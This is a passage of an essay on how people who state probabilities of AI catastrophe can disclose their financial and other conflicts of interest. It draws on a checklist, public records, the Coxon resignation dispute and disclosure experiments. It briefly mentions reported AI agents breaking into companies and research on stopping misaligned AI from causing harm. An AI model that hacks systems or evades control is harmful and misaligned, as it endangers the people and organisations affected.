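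A speaker can also change the number by choosing what to assume. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI by 2050, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. They can truthfully say "20%" or "10%", depending on whether they assume that someone builds it. A campaigner has a reason to prefer the larger number, and a chip maker has a reason to prefer the smaller one. Stating the condition removes most of the benefit of choosing, as in "10% by 2050, or 20% if someone builds superintelligent AI by then."

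Declining to give a number doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, called such estimates "just guessing" and said only that the risk was "not zero". That could mean one in a million or 60%, and her employment is a conflict either way.

### Listing the interests

GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioral and social scientists who use language models in their research, offers a good starting list for a disclosure. According to its *Expert panel* page, 80 researchers from a wide range of fields developed it. It appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Most of its 14 required items cover technical details such as the exact model and the prompts. The last, item G.1, covers competing interests.

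Authors answer "yes" or "no" to item G.1 and describe any ties. The table lists the ties the item names and what a person stating a probability of catastrophe should add.

| Field | Named in GUIDE-LLM | Add for a stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Research funding from, or joint research with, a company that has an interest in language models | Money from charities, foundations and governments with a stake in the debate |
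| Computing and models | Free computing or model access | Its approximate market value |
| Posts | Current and former affiliations with such a company | Posts at advocacy groups, and jobs under negotiation |
| Investments | Personal investments, such as stocks | Options, promised shares, and bets that pay off if AI shares fall |
| Relationships | Relatives who work at such a company | Close friends who work there, and relatives' shares |
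| Fundraising | Not named | Appeals, grant applications and share sales under way |
| Public commitments | Not named | Books, campaigns, wagers and earlier figures that would be awkward to abandon |
| Communications help | Not named | Anyone who paid for, coached, arranged or filmed the appearance |

The additions are needed partly because item G.1 covers only ties to organizations with a financial interest in language models. These include Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as specialized AI companies, but not a safety charity that owns no AI shares, so an advocate who works for such a charity could truthfully answer "no".

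Authors must disclose these ties "regardless of whether or not you believe they impacted the research". This is probably the most valuable instruction in the item. If authors disclosed only the ties they thought had influenced them, the people whose interests had changed their beliefs most thoroughly would sincerely report no influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found academics who apparently used that test to decide whether to disclose industry funding. Requiring everyone to list such ties also makes disclosure less embarrassing.

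Including interests regardless of their apparent relevance makes the list longer, and a trivial tie can hide a large one. Speakers can address this by listing the largest interests first. They should rank them by size rather than by how much influence they feel, because otherwise they are again relying on their own judgment of what is relevant.

Stating that you have no conflicts is useful too. A speaker who says "I have no money, job or relatives in AI, and I am not raising funds" leaves much less doubt than one who doesn't mention conflicts.

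Marks and Vollberg (2026) included a completed checklist with *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, their study of how models rate monetary gains and losses. In a short note on the title page, they also disclose that Joseph Marks works at NatWest Group, a British bank, that he did the research in a personal capacity, and that the bank had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The note is a good model for describing an employer's control. A researcher at an AI company would also need to disclose their shares, which matter more and which they keep even when they speak in a personal capacity.

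Fundraising belongs on the list even when the fundraiser is quoting someone else's estimate. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a show about AI risk, put his guest Alex Turner's estimate in the headline of *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* and asked for donations in the same post. Similarly, in July, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026) combined news of AI agents breaking into companies with an appeal to fund the show. Shapira is open about the fundraising and names the nonprofit that sponsors the show. Turner's disclosure would cover any shares he kept from Google, while Shapira's would cover the donation drive and his commitment to a more pessimistic position, which he also states.

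GUIDE-LLM recommends short, specific answers and advises researchers to complete the checklist as they work instead of at the end. People who often give interviews would also benefit from keeping a current list of their conflicts of interest. They wouldn't have to remember every grant and stock option while a host waits, and they would have less chance to tailor the list to the audience.

### Giving the size

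Item G.1 requires no amounts, so an author with $500 of stock and one with $50 million could give the same answer. Readers need to tell these apart, but they rarely need an exact sum. A band is usually enough, with each band about ten times the one below it: under $10,000, up to $100,000, up to $1 million, and so on.

Exact values also go out of date quickly. An employee's 50,000 Anthropic shares were worth $4.15 million at the offer price in November 2026, about $5.6 million when trading opened, and about $4.9 million at the close that day, all within the same band. Bands also protect privacy, which matters most when the shares belong to a relative who never chose to speak about AI.

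A dollar range does little to show how much the money matters to the person, but adding a short phrase such as "most of what I own" or "less than a tenth of what I own" mostly solves this problem.

A disclosure of equity pledged to charity should give both the total holding and the amount left after the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, once wrote that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity but that the pledge was not legally binding. Disclosing only the remaining 20% would understate the interest, because people care about how much they can give, while disclosing only the total would overstate what the couple could spend on themselves.

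People reasonably disagree about how far back a disclosure should go. GUIDE-LLM covers funding for other projects "within the past years", without specifying how many. Three years, as in several existing rules, seems sensible for fees and grants, since a small payment from 2015 is unlikely to matter now. But someone who spent their twenties at an AI company or a safety charity may have formed their view of the danger there, and can mention the job in one line however old it is. Shares that a person still holds are a current interest, even if they earned them long ago.

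Speakers can mostly leave out broad index funds. Suppose a teacher has a $200,000 pension in such funds, with a fifth of it in companies that depend on AI. If those companies lose 10% of their value, the pension falls by $4,000, or 2%. The same 10% fall would cost an engineer with $2 million of Nvidia shares $200,000. For the teacher, "broad index funds only" is enough. The exemption shouldn't cover technology funds or a fund that the speaker manages.

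A consultant whose contract forbids naming a client can often still describe it: "A company that sells AI software pays me between $10,000 and $100,000 a year, and my contract stops me naming it." If the contract forbids even that, the consultant can say that they have interests they can't disclose, or decline to give a probability. Giving a probability without mentioning the interests is worse than either, because the audience will assume there are none. Speakers should also disclose any contract that restricts what they may say about a company, particularly if they could lose shares by criticizing it.

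### Explaining which way it might push

For each large interest, the speaker should explain what they would gain or lose and how that might affect the figure. For example, "A pause would cut the value of my shares, so I have a reason to guess low" gives listeners a specific claim they can dispute. "I own shares, so be careful" is not much help, because listeners may disagree about whether the shares would push the figure up or down. If the speaker has interests that push in both directions, they can list both. Estimating the net effect would add another guess by the person with the conflict.

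Karnofsky has disclosed more than most people in the field. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy and said he wanted his role in its funding decisions to be less ambiguous, partly because he was married to the president of a major AI company. A reader quoted in the comments a fuller disclosure he had made in another post, which said that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a "financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse".

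A reader then guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. He added that he didn't expect everyone to agree or to find this reassuring, and that his wife was not planning to sell all her shares.

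The reply is useful because readers can check it. They can look up what he has proposed and ask whether it would hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Support for a pause, for example, would probably cost him money. The reply is a limited model for disclosing interests beside a probability, because it concerns the effect of his policies and not whether his estimate of the danger is too high or too low. It also covers only the equity, and a man whose wife runs an AI company may find it hard to believe that the company will do terrible harm, whatever her shares are worth.

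Karnofsky once mentioned his marriage in a post without mentioning his wife's Anthropic shares, because he expected readers to assume that she had a lot of them. He later edited the post to say that she did, and to add her OpenAI equity, which he had also left out. A disclosure should state the financial interest even when it seems to follow from the relationship. Many readers don't know that founders usually own large stakes, and nobody could have guessed the OpenAI holding from her job at Anthropic.

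He declined to publish the exact amount because he didn't think readers needed it to judge his statements. They didn't need it to the dollar, but a range would have helped, since it matters somewhat whether a household has $1 million or several billion at stake.

### Dating the statement

A disclosure without a date can become misleading when the facts behind it change. Karnofsky's old wording described an interest he had through his wife. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 also attributes options and promised shares to him, so quoting the old wording now would leave out his own holdings. The share price was still blank when Anthropic filed, as thezvi noted in *AI #192*, so a dollar value written that week would have been partly guesswork. By late November, anyone could look up the price.

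Speakers should revise the statement when they change jobs, receive a large grant, buy or sell shares, or change their probability, and they should keep old versions available. Readers could then see whether someone's estimate fell soon after they joined a lab, or rose during a funding appeal. Such timing would not prove bias, but it would be worth asking about.

### Putting it beside the figure

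In the Doom Debates episode with Turner, the discussion of his p(doom) begins at 19 minutes and the segment on the donation drive begins at 41 minutes. Many people will see the estimate in a clip, and a one-minute clip of it won't include the donation drive.

The best way to keep the interest and the figure together is to put them in the same sentence, so that an editor would have to split the sentence to separate them. On social media, the interest belongs in the same post as the figure, since people can share a post without the reply beneath it. A newspaper interviewee can't control the headline, but can ask the reporter to print the interest wherever the figure appears. A full list of interests can go on a website as long as a short version stays with the figure.

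A short disclosure doesn't have to be elegant. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, released video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Mary Phuong, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. She works on preventing misaligned AI systems inside the company from causing severe harm, according to *Mary Phuong*, a profile published by the research training program MATS. When the conversation turned to marketing, she encouraged suspicion of herself because a lab pays her, according to a paraphrase by the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

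Phuong mentioned her pay when it was relevant, and simply enough that a news summary in another language still included it. But the disclosure leaves out which way her interests might bias her. Her salary from Google could make her reluctant to alarm people, while her specialty would matter less if AI systems were easy to control, which could push her the other way. Amar Ujala's *'AI से दूर ही रहे परिवार तो अच्छा'* reported that she feared people could lose control of AI and that she did not consider extinction certain, but neither statement gives a probability.

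Others in the series did give figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he considered absurdly high. Adding a sentence like Phuong's to either estimate, and saying which way the conflict might bias it, would take only a few seconds.

The publisher of an interview has interests too, and Palisade disclosed several of its own. It broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. It found its interviewees through its own contacts. People with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The only former Anthropic employee among those 12 was Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director,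 and a clip of him should mention both jobs.

Palisade's admissions help with the selection effect, which individual speakers can't disclose. A viewer who knows how Palisade chose the interviewees won't mistake their estimates of a coin toss and "at least 10%" for the range of opinion in the field. SMARTmania reported those estimates alongside a broader survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, in which 1,489 researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so that sample has a selection problem too.

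### Four model disclosures and a bad one

The people and organizations in these examples are invented. The first speaker runs an AI company.

> I think there is a 12% chance that AI kills most people by 2045, assuming that companies keep improving it at about today's pace. I run Marlow AI and own about 4% of it, worth over $1 billion, which is nearly everything I have. A pause would cut that value, so I have a reason to guess low. We also sell ourselves as the careful company, so I have a reason not to guess very low. My sister works for a chip maker. (December 5, 2026)

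The sister's job probably matters far less than the shares, so it comes last. The second speaker gives away money.

> I think there is a 6% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, allowing for whatever governments may do about it. I direct AI grants at the Linden Fund, which has spent $300 million on this danger since 2016. I would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be tiny, which might push my figure up. About a tenth of our endowment is in AI companies that a pause would hurt, which might push it down. My own savings are in broad index funds. (December 5, 2026)

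The third is an advocate.

> I think there is a 40% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040 if no treaty limits its development. Hold the Line, a campaign that lives on donations, pays my salary and is trying to raise $3 million by New Year. A frightening figure probably helps. I have been saying "at least a third" since 2023, so a much lower one would be awkward. One of our donors paid a public relations firm to prepare me for this interview. I own no AI shares. (December 5, 2026)

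The skeptic has a different set of ties, including one that a contract partly hides.

> I think there is less than a 1% chance that AI kills a billion people by 2050, even without new regulation. I am a professor, and I have earned between $10,000 and $100,000 from a book arguing that the danger is exaggerated, so I would find it hard to raise my figure. A cloud company gives my group free computing worth about $200,000 a year. A company that sells AI software pays me a five-figure fee, and my contract stops me naming it. Both ties give me a reason to guess low. (December 5, 2026)

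Each of these takes about half a minute to read aloud, which is too long for most interviews. The spoken versions below keep the claim and the largest interests.

| Speaker | Spoken form |
|---|---|
| Lab head | "I run an AI company and own a lot of it, and at today's pace I'd say there's a 12% chance AI kills most of us by 2045." |
| Funder | "My foundation has spent $300 million on this problem and owns AI shares, and I'd put extinction from AI at 6% by 2100." |
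| Advocate | "I'm raising money to campaign for a treaty, and without one I think there's a 40% chance AI wipes us out by 2040." |
| Skeptic | "I wrote a book saying this fear is overblown, and AI companies support my work, but I'd say under 1% for a billion deaths by 2050." |

All four state the interest first because an editor looking for a short clip will often start at the beginning of the sentence and stop after the number.

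The bad example comes from an investor who hosts a podcast.

> My p(doom) is 20%. I have various relationships in AI, which are listed on my website. None of them has influenced my thinking, and I have never taken a salary from an AI company.

The investor gives no event, deadline or condition, so the 20% could refer to extinction this decade or to a bad century. "Various relationships" could mean a few lunches or a large fund, and the details are on a website that listeners are unlikely to visit. Listeners can't check the claim that nothing influenced the investor's thinking, and the investor is badly placed to judge it. The last clause may be true, but it invites listeners to infer that no money is involved, when investors are paid in profits and fees. The disclosure also has no date and doesn't indicate in which direction the interests might bias the estimate. One sentence could fix most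 of this: "My fund has about $40 million in AI start-ups, which a pause would hurt, and I think there's a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2060 if nobody slows it down."

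## Checking whether a disclosure is complete

A clear, specific disclosure can still omit the speaker's largest interest, and readers can't tell from the wording. They can check parts of the disclosure against other records. Marks and Vollberg give the number of the Swiss National Science Foundation grant that supported one of them and paid about $70 for access to language models, so anyone can look up the grant. They also state that no AI company gave them money, computing or access to models, but no register exists for checking that. Public records are useful for confirming declared ties and sometimes reveal undeclared ones, but they can hardly ever prove that a disclosure is complete.

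### Records an outsider can search

The table lists the main American records.

| Record | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies' filings | Holdings of directors, top executives and owners of more than 5%; insiders' trades | Ordinary employees' shares |
| Fund managers' quarterly reports (Form 13F) | US-listed shares, if the manager has at least $100 million of them | Stakes in private companies; the fund's own investors |
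| Charities' tax returns (Form 990) | Directors, best-paid staff, grants to organizations, largest contractors | Donors' names; names of individuals who received grants |
| Private foundations' tax returns (Form 990-PF) | Donors, investments and each grant | Where the recipients passed the money on |
| Grant databases | Recipient, amount and purpose | Grants the funder chose not to publish; friendships behind a grant |
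| Lobbying registers | Clients, fees and subjects | Unpaid lobbying; work with the media |
| Employment histories, such as CVs and LinkedIn pages | Jobs and rough dates | Shares, private consulting and jobs under negotiation |

For people who work at AI companies, the most important gap in public records is ordinary employees' shares. Directors and executive officers of a listed company must report their trades within two business days, but a researcher there who sells $5 million of stock doesn't have to disclose the sale publicly. Private companies reveal even less. Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, publishes no list of shareholders. Britain publishes one for its private companies, but it leaves out options. An employment history can therefore be more useful than a securities filing. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 and stayed almost certainly has a large stake.

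Private funds are nearly as hard to check. A venture capital fund that holds only start-ups has no listed shares to report on Form 13F. Its manager may have to report the fund's size to regulators, but the public version of that report does not list the start-ups or the fund's investors.

Tax returns show more about nonprofits, but they come out late. A charity's return for 2026 is due in May 2027, or in November with an extension, so a payment made in January 2026 may not become public for 22 months. The public copy omits donors' names unless the charity is a private foundation. Donors to a private foundation can still avoid being named by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at a large charity that passes the money on. The large charity's return then lists the grant but not the person who recommended it.

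Money for publicity is especially hard to trace. When a campaign or political committee pays a consulting firm, the payment appears in federal election records, but nobody has to report what the firm then pays individual influencers, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA Influencers Allegedly Use Secret Group Chats Named After Trump Shooting*. An industry group can benefit from the same gap if it pays for TikTok videos through an agency, as Build American AI reportedly did. On the other side of the debate, the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety videos and similar material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A charity's tax return gives only totals for grants to individuals, so viewers mostly depend on the creators to disclose the money.

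### Jacob Coxon's shares and publicity

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Evan Hubinger's estimate, disclosed some interests that no public record would have revealed. He also gave answers about his publicity that reporters later challenged.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives a timeframe but no probability. He had already given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press reported that, by his own account, he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

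The next day he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He explained that employees had to stay six months before any equity vested and that he had left after four. He added that he still had equity in OpenAI.

Critics disputed Coxon's employment dates. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes Jordan Schachtel, who used a photograph from a July conference to argue that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. If the six-month rule is right, no shares would have vested after either two months or four, but the difference affects how much he could have learned about the company.

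The OpenAI equity matters more for judging whether the disclosure was complete. Many people will have heard only that he gave up his Anthropic shares, and some will have concluded that he had no financial stake in AI. He didn't tell Axios what his OpenAI stake was worth, and outsiders could only guess it from his years at the company.

Coxon's answers about outside help are harder to assess. On September 9, Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing and coming out, and he replied, "Not at all". His denial to the Washington Post was narrower. In the newspaper's paraphrase, quoted in Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), he said he hadn't worked with any organizations to promote the announcement before posting it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds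 that he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community.

On September 24, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence was booking Jacob Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the publication's summary on the forum Free Republic. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the arrangement and a September 9 email in which the firm tried to book him. One source also said that the firm had booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in advance for interviews that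 would coincide with Coxon's announcement. The firm does not publicly list Coxon as a client, and neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| None of his Anthropic shares had vested | His statement, which fits even his critics' dates | Undisputed, but outsiders can't verify it |
| He owns OpenAI equity | His statement | Undisputed; size unknown |
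| Other people helped spread his post | His own accounts of the advice and the group chat | Established |
| The firm tried to book an interview for him on September 9 | An email and two unnamed sources | Well supported |
| The firm was working with him before he posted | One source's account of Soares' bookings | Disputed |
| Somebody paid the firm for this work | None in these reports | Unknown |

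The email is dated the day after Coxon posted, so it does not contradict the denial to the Post. It is much harder to reconcile with his answer "Not at all". He could have been telling the truth if the firm was acting without his agreement, or if he accepted its help later on the day of the Fox interview. Otherwise the answer was wrong, and the group chat makes it look incomplete even if the firm's role is ignored.

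Soares' bookings would show that the firm knew what was coming, but not that Coxon told it. Coxon had consulted people in the AI safety community, and the firm works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, so somebody else could have told the firm. The firm's client list doesn't establish its motives either, since it has worked with people who expect extinction but has also represented the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and advised Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

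Public records may eventually help a little. A charity must list its five highest-paid outside contractors if they received more than $100,000 each. If a charity paid the firm that much in 2026, the payment could appear on a return filed as late as November 2027. The entry would not show whose interviews the money covered, however. The lobbying register would not help, because booking a television interview isn't lobbying.

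Critics also found a $20,000 scholarship that, according to Townhall, Coxon received in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Private foundations generally have to list such grants on their tax returns, so a reader can check this one there. Under a three-year look-back rule, he wouldn't have had to disclose it in 2026. Townhall also emphasizes that AI safety advocates shared his post within minutes, but that is better evidence that they are a network of attentive friends than that anyone was paid.

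Coxon also had an interest tied to his future work, which received less attention. According to Gizmodo, he said he might next produce independent commentary on AI or work for an auditing or transparency agency. Fear of AI would increase demand for either kind of work.

None of this affects how likely AI is to kill everyone, since a publicity firm can help a warning reach more people but can't change what future AI systems will do. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same as Coxon. The firm may also have had little to do with the popularity of his post. Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image.

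Coxon's reliability matters for claims that rest on his word, such as his account of how frightened senior people at the labs are in private. If he misled Baier, readers have reason to trust that account less. Hubinger's agreement gives it some support, but he can speak with authority only about his own beliefs and what colleagues have told him.

### Five authors of a 2024 policy article

People who want to wait for more evidence before regulating AI have also failed to disclose interests. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose.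 Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl.).

The omission was serious because the article was written to influence policy, and regulation could affect all of these companies. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which seems too strong, because a reader who searched for Pineau's name would have quickly found her job at Meta. But a legislator's aide who saw only university affiliations would have had no reason to search, so disclosure belongs in the article itself.

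The authors had responded in part in October 2024, before Casper and colleagues' paper appeared, by adding a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the article reflected their personal views. Readers can tell from the note that affiliations are missing, but not which authors or companies are involved, though naming them would have taken only about two lines.

The article argued for a position and gave no probability of catastrophe, so readers have no figure to adjust for the five authors' interests. The ties don't refute the argument either. Casper and colleagues report no such ties for the other twelve authors, who signed the same text, and warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp. Casper and colleagues are also opponents in the dispute, since they think waiting for strong evidence can prevent governments from ever collecting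 it.

Checking this case required only a list of authors and a search engine, whereas in Coxon's case Pirate Wires needed a leaked email and people willing to talk. Comparing counts of exposed omissions is a poor way to tell which side conceals more, because company roles are much easier to discover than help with publicity.

### How often researchers leave ties out

Nobody appears to have measured how often people who state a probability of AI catastrophe omit an interest. The best measurements of omitted interests come from academic papers, particularly papers about social media.

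Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed one anywhere, including in the acknowledgments. About three in five papers with a tie therefore did not reveal it. Of 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

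The definition of a tie is broad enough that one to Google counts even if the paper is about Facebook. The most common kind was past collaboration, which many researchers wouldn't regard as a conflict. The figures therefore don't show that half of these papers are biased, or that the authors lied. Editors had ties too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with recent industry ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

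The researchers also tested their search on editors, whose CVs they could consult. CVs list grants that never appear in papers or company announcements. The other public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a professor has had company funding, and a search would reveal 14% of such cases. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 46% (0.43 / 0.93). This somewhat understates the value of searching, because the 14% is the share of funded years that a search reveals, not the share of funded people. A professor with five funded years, each with an independent 14% chance of appearing, would show up 53% of the time, and an empty search would lower the probability to 32%. Asking the professor for a full CV would probably be more effective than searching.

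Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a cruder comparison in their 2025 article on technology research. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships, but the researchers found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers. They blame lax norms more than deliberate concealment, and note that journals have few formal ways to check what researchers declare.

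*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than a third. These affiliations were printed on the papers, so the figures measure industry involvement rather than non-disclosure. The study didn't cover shares, consulting fees or past jobs, and the rate of undisclosed ties in this field remains unknown.

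Bosten and Kleinberg found that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement for authors, and they suggest a checkbox. A few years earlier, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) looked at the wider field of machine learning and found explicit conflict-of-interest statements in just three of more than ten thousand conference papers, although 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged industry support. The search used the terms "conflict of interest" and "disclosure", so it would have missed a statement headed "competing interests", but the number found would probably still have been tiny if that term had been included.

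Readers can infer less from an AI researcher's missing disclosure than from a medical researcher's, because medical journals have required disclosure for years. Many AI researchers may never have had to write one, so leaving it out is often just the field's habit.

### Signs that something is missing

| Sign | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The denial is narrower than the question | "No organization helped me before I posted" | "Who has helped you, before or since?" |
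| The statement covers only one company | "I own no Anthropic shares", from someone who also worked at OpenAI | "Do you have shares or options in any AI company, directly or through a fund?" |
| The speaker mentions ties without naming them | The note about "unlisted affiliations" | "Which authors, and which companies?" |
| The speaker's career makes an unmentioned interest likely | A former lab employee lists the job but no equity | "What did you keep when you left?" |
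| The speaker uses different titles in different places | A professor on an article, a company founder at a conference | "What posts do you hold today?" |
| The publicity looks professional, but the speaker credits nobody | Allies' interviews begin within hours of a resignation | "Did anyone arrange, pay for or coach you for this?" |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An editor may have cut the list of affiliations, or the speaker may have misunderstood the question. Asking before accusing anyone of concealment is fairer, and the answer is often more informative than the omission. The wording of the question also matters, because "Do you have any conflicts?" lets the speaker decide what counts as one. Baier's question about "any third parties" was broad enough that other people could later test the answer.

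## What disclosure does to speakers and audiences: the experiments

Even a complete and honest disclosure can leave the audience worse off. Psychologists and economists have tested this for two decades, usually by paying some people to mislead others about something trivial, such as how much money is in a jar.

### Advice about jars of coins

The best-known test is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Daylian Cain's dissertation of the same title describes it in detail. The researchers randomly assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be advisers or estimators. Six jars each held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine a jar closely and knew it was worth between $10 and $30. Estimators read an anonymous adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

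An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for one that was more than $5 out. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they had every reason to be helpful. The others earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some estimators paired with these conflicted advisers read, in large bold type under the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed. The rest did not know. (At the end, the researchers paid everyone for one round chosen at random, plus $7.50 for taking part.)

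Advisers also wrote down what they privately thought the jar was worth and earned up to $2 for accuracy. The researchers could therefore compare what advisers said with what they believed, which nobody can do for a stated probability of AI catastrophe.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
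| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers inflated their own estimates. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. The extra discounting was not statistically significant. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

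Conflicted advisers also privately valued the jars more than a dollar higher than the other advisers did. This difference could be due to chance, but motivated belief would produce the same result.

The experiment had only 43 conflicted advisers. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. The average guess under disclosure almost exactly matched the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were less accurate because they were more scattered.

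A second experiment in the dissertation fixed most of these problems. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, by about $25,600 instead of $11,200. But the larger discount didn't offset the $19,000 rise in the average suggestion, and estimators who knew about the conflict earned over a third less than those who didn't.

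### Why a warning can make the advice worse

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the extra inflation. *Strategic exaggeration* means inflating a claim to offset the discount the speaker expects listeners to apply. A campaigner who believes 10%, and expects listeners to halve any figure from a fundraiser, might say 20%. If the listeners take off only a quarter, they will end up at 15%. *Moral licensing* means feeling free to behave worse after doing something good. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel that the audience has been warned and is now responsible for protecting itself.

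*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two explanations separately, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarizes the results. When disclosure led advisers to change their advice, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they thought an informed audience would reject an obvious exaggeration. In the licensing study, people judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict beforehand. Because this study directly measured people's judgments, it is weaker evidence about how they behave.

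Moral licensing in general has since replicated poorly. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples 2.5 times as large. About 73% of the original findings showed licensing, but only 8% of the replications did. In 20% of the replications, good behavior led to more good behavior. Don Moore, a co-author of the coin-jar study, helped run the project, which makes its results somewhat more credible because they are unfavorable to his earlier work.

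The replications did not test licensing by disclosure, which may work differently because a disclosure changes what the audience knows about the advice that comes with it, whereas buying a green product has nothing to do with the cheating that follows. Still, the failed replications make moral licensing a less convincing explanation for the coin-jar result. The result does not depend on moral licensing, since strategic exaggeration could produce the same inflation.

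### Why audiences correct too little

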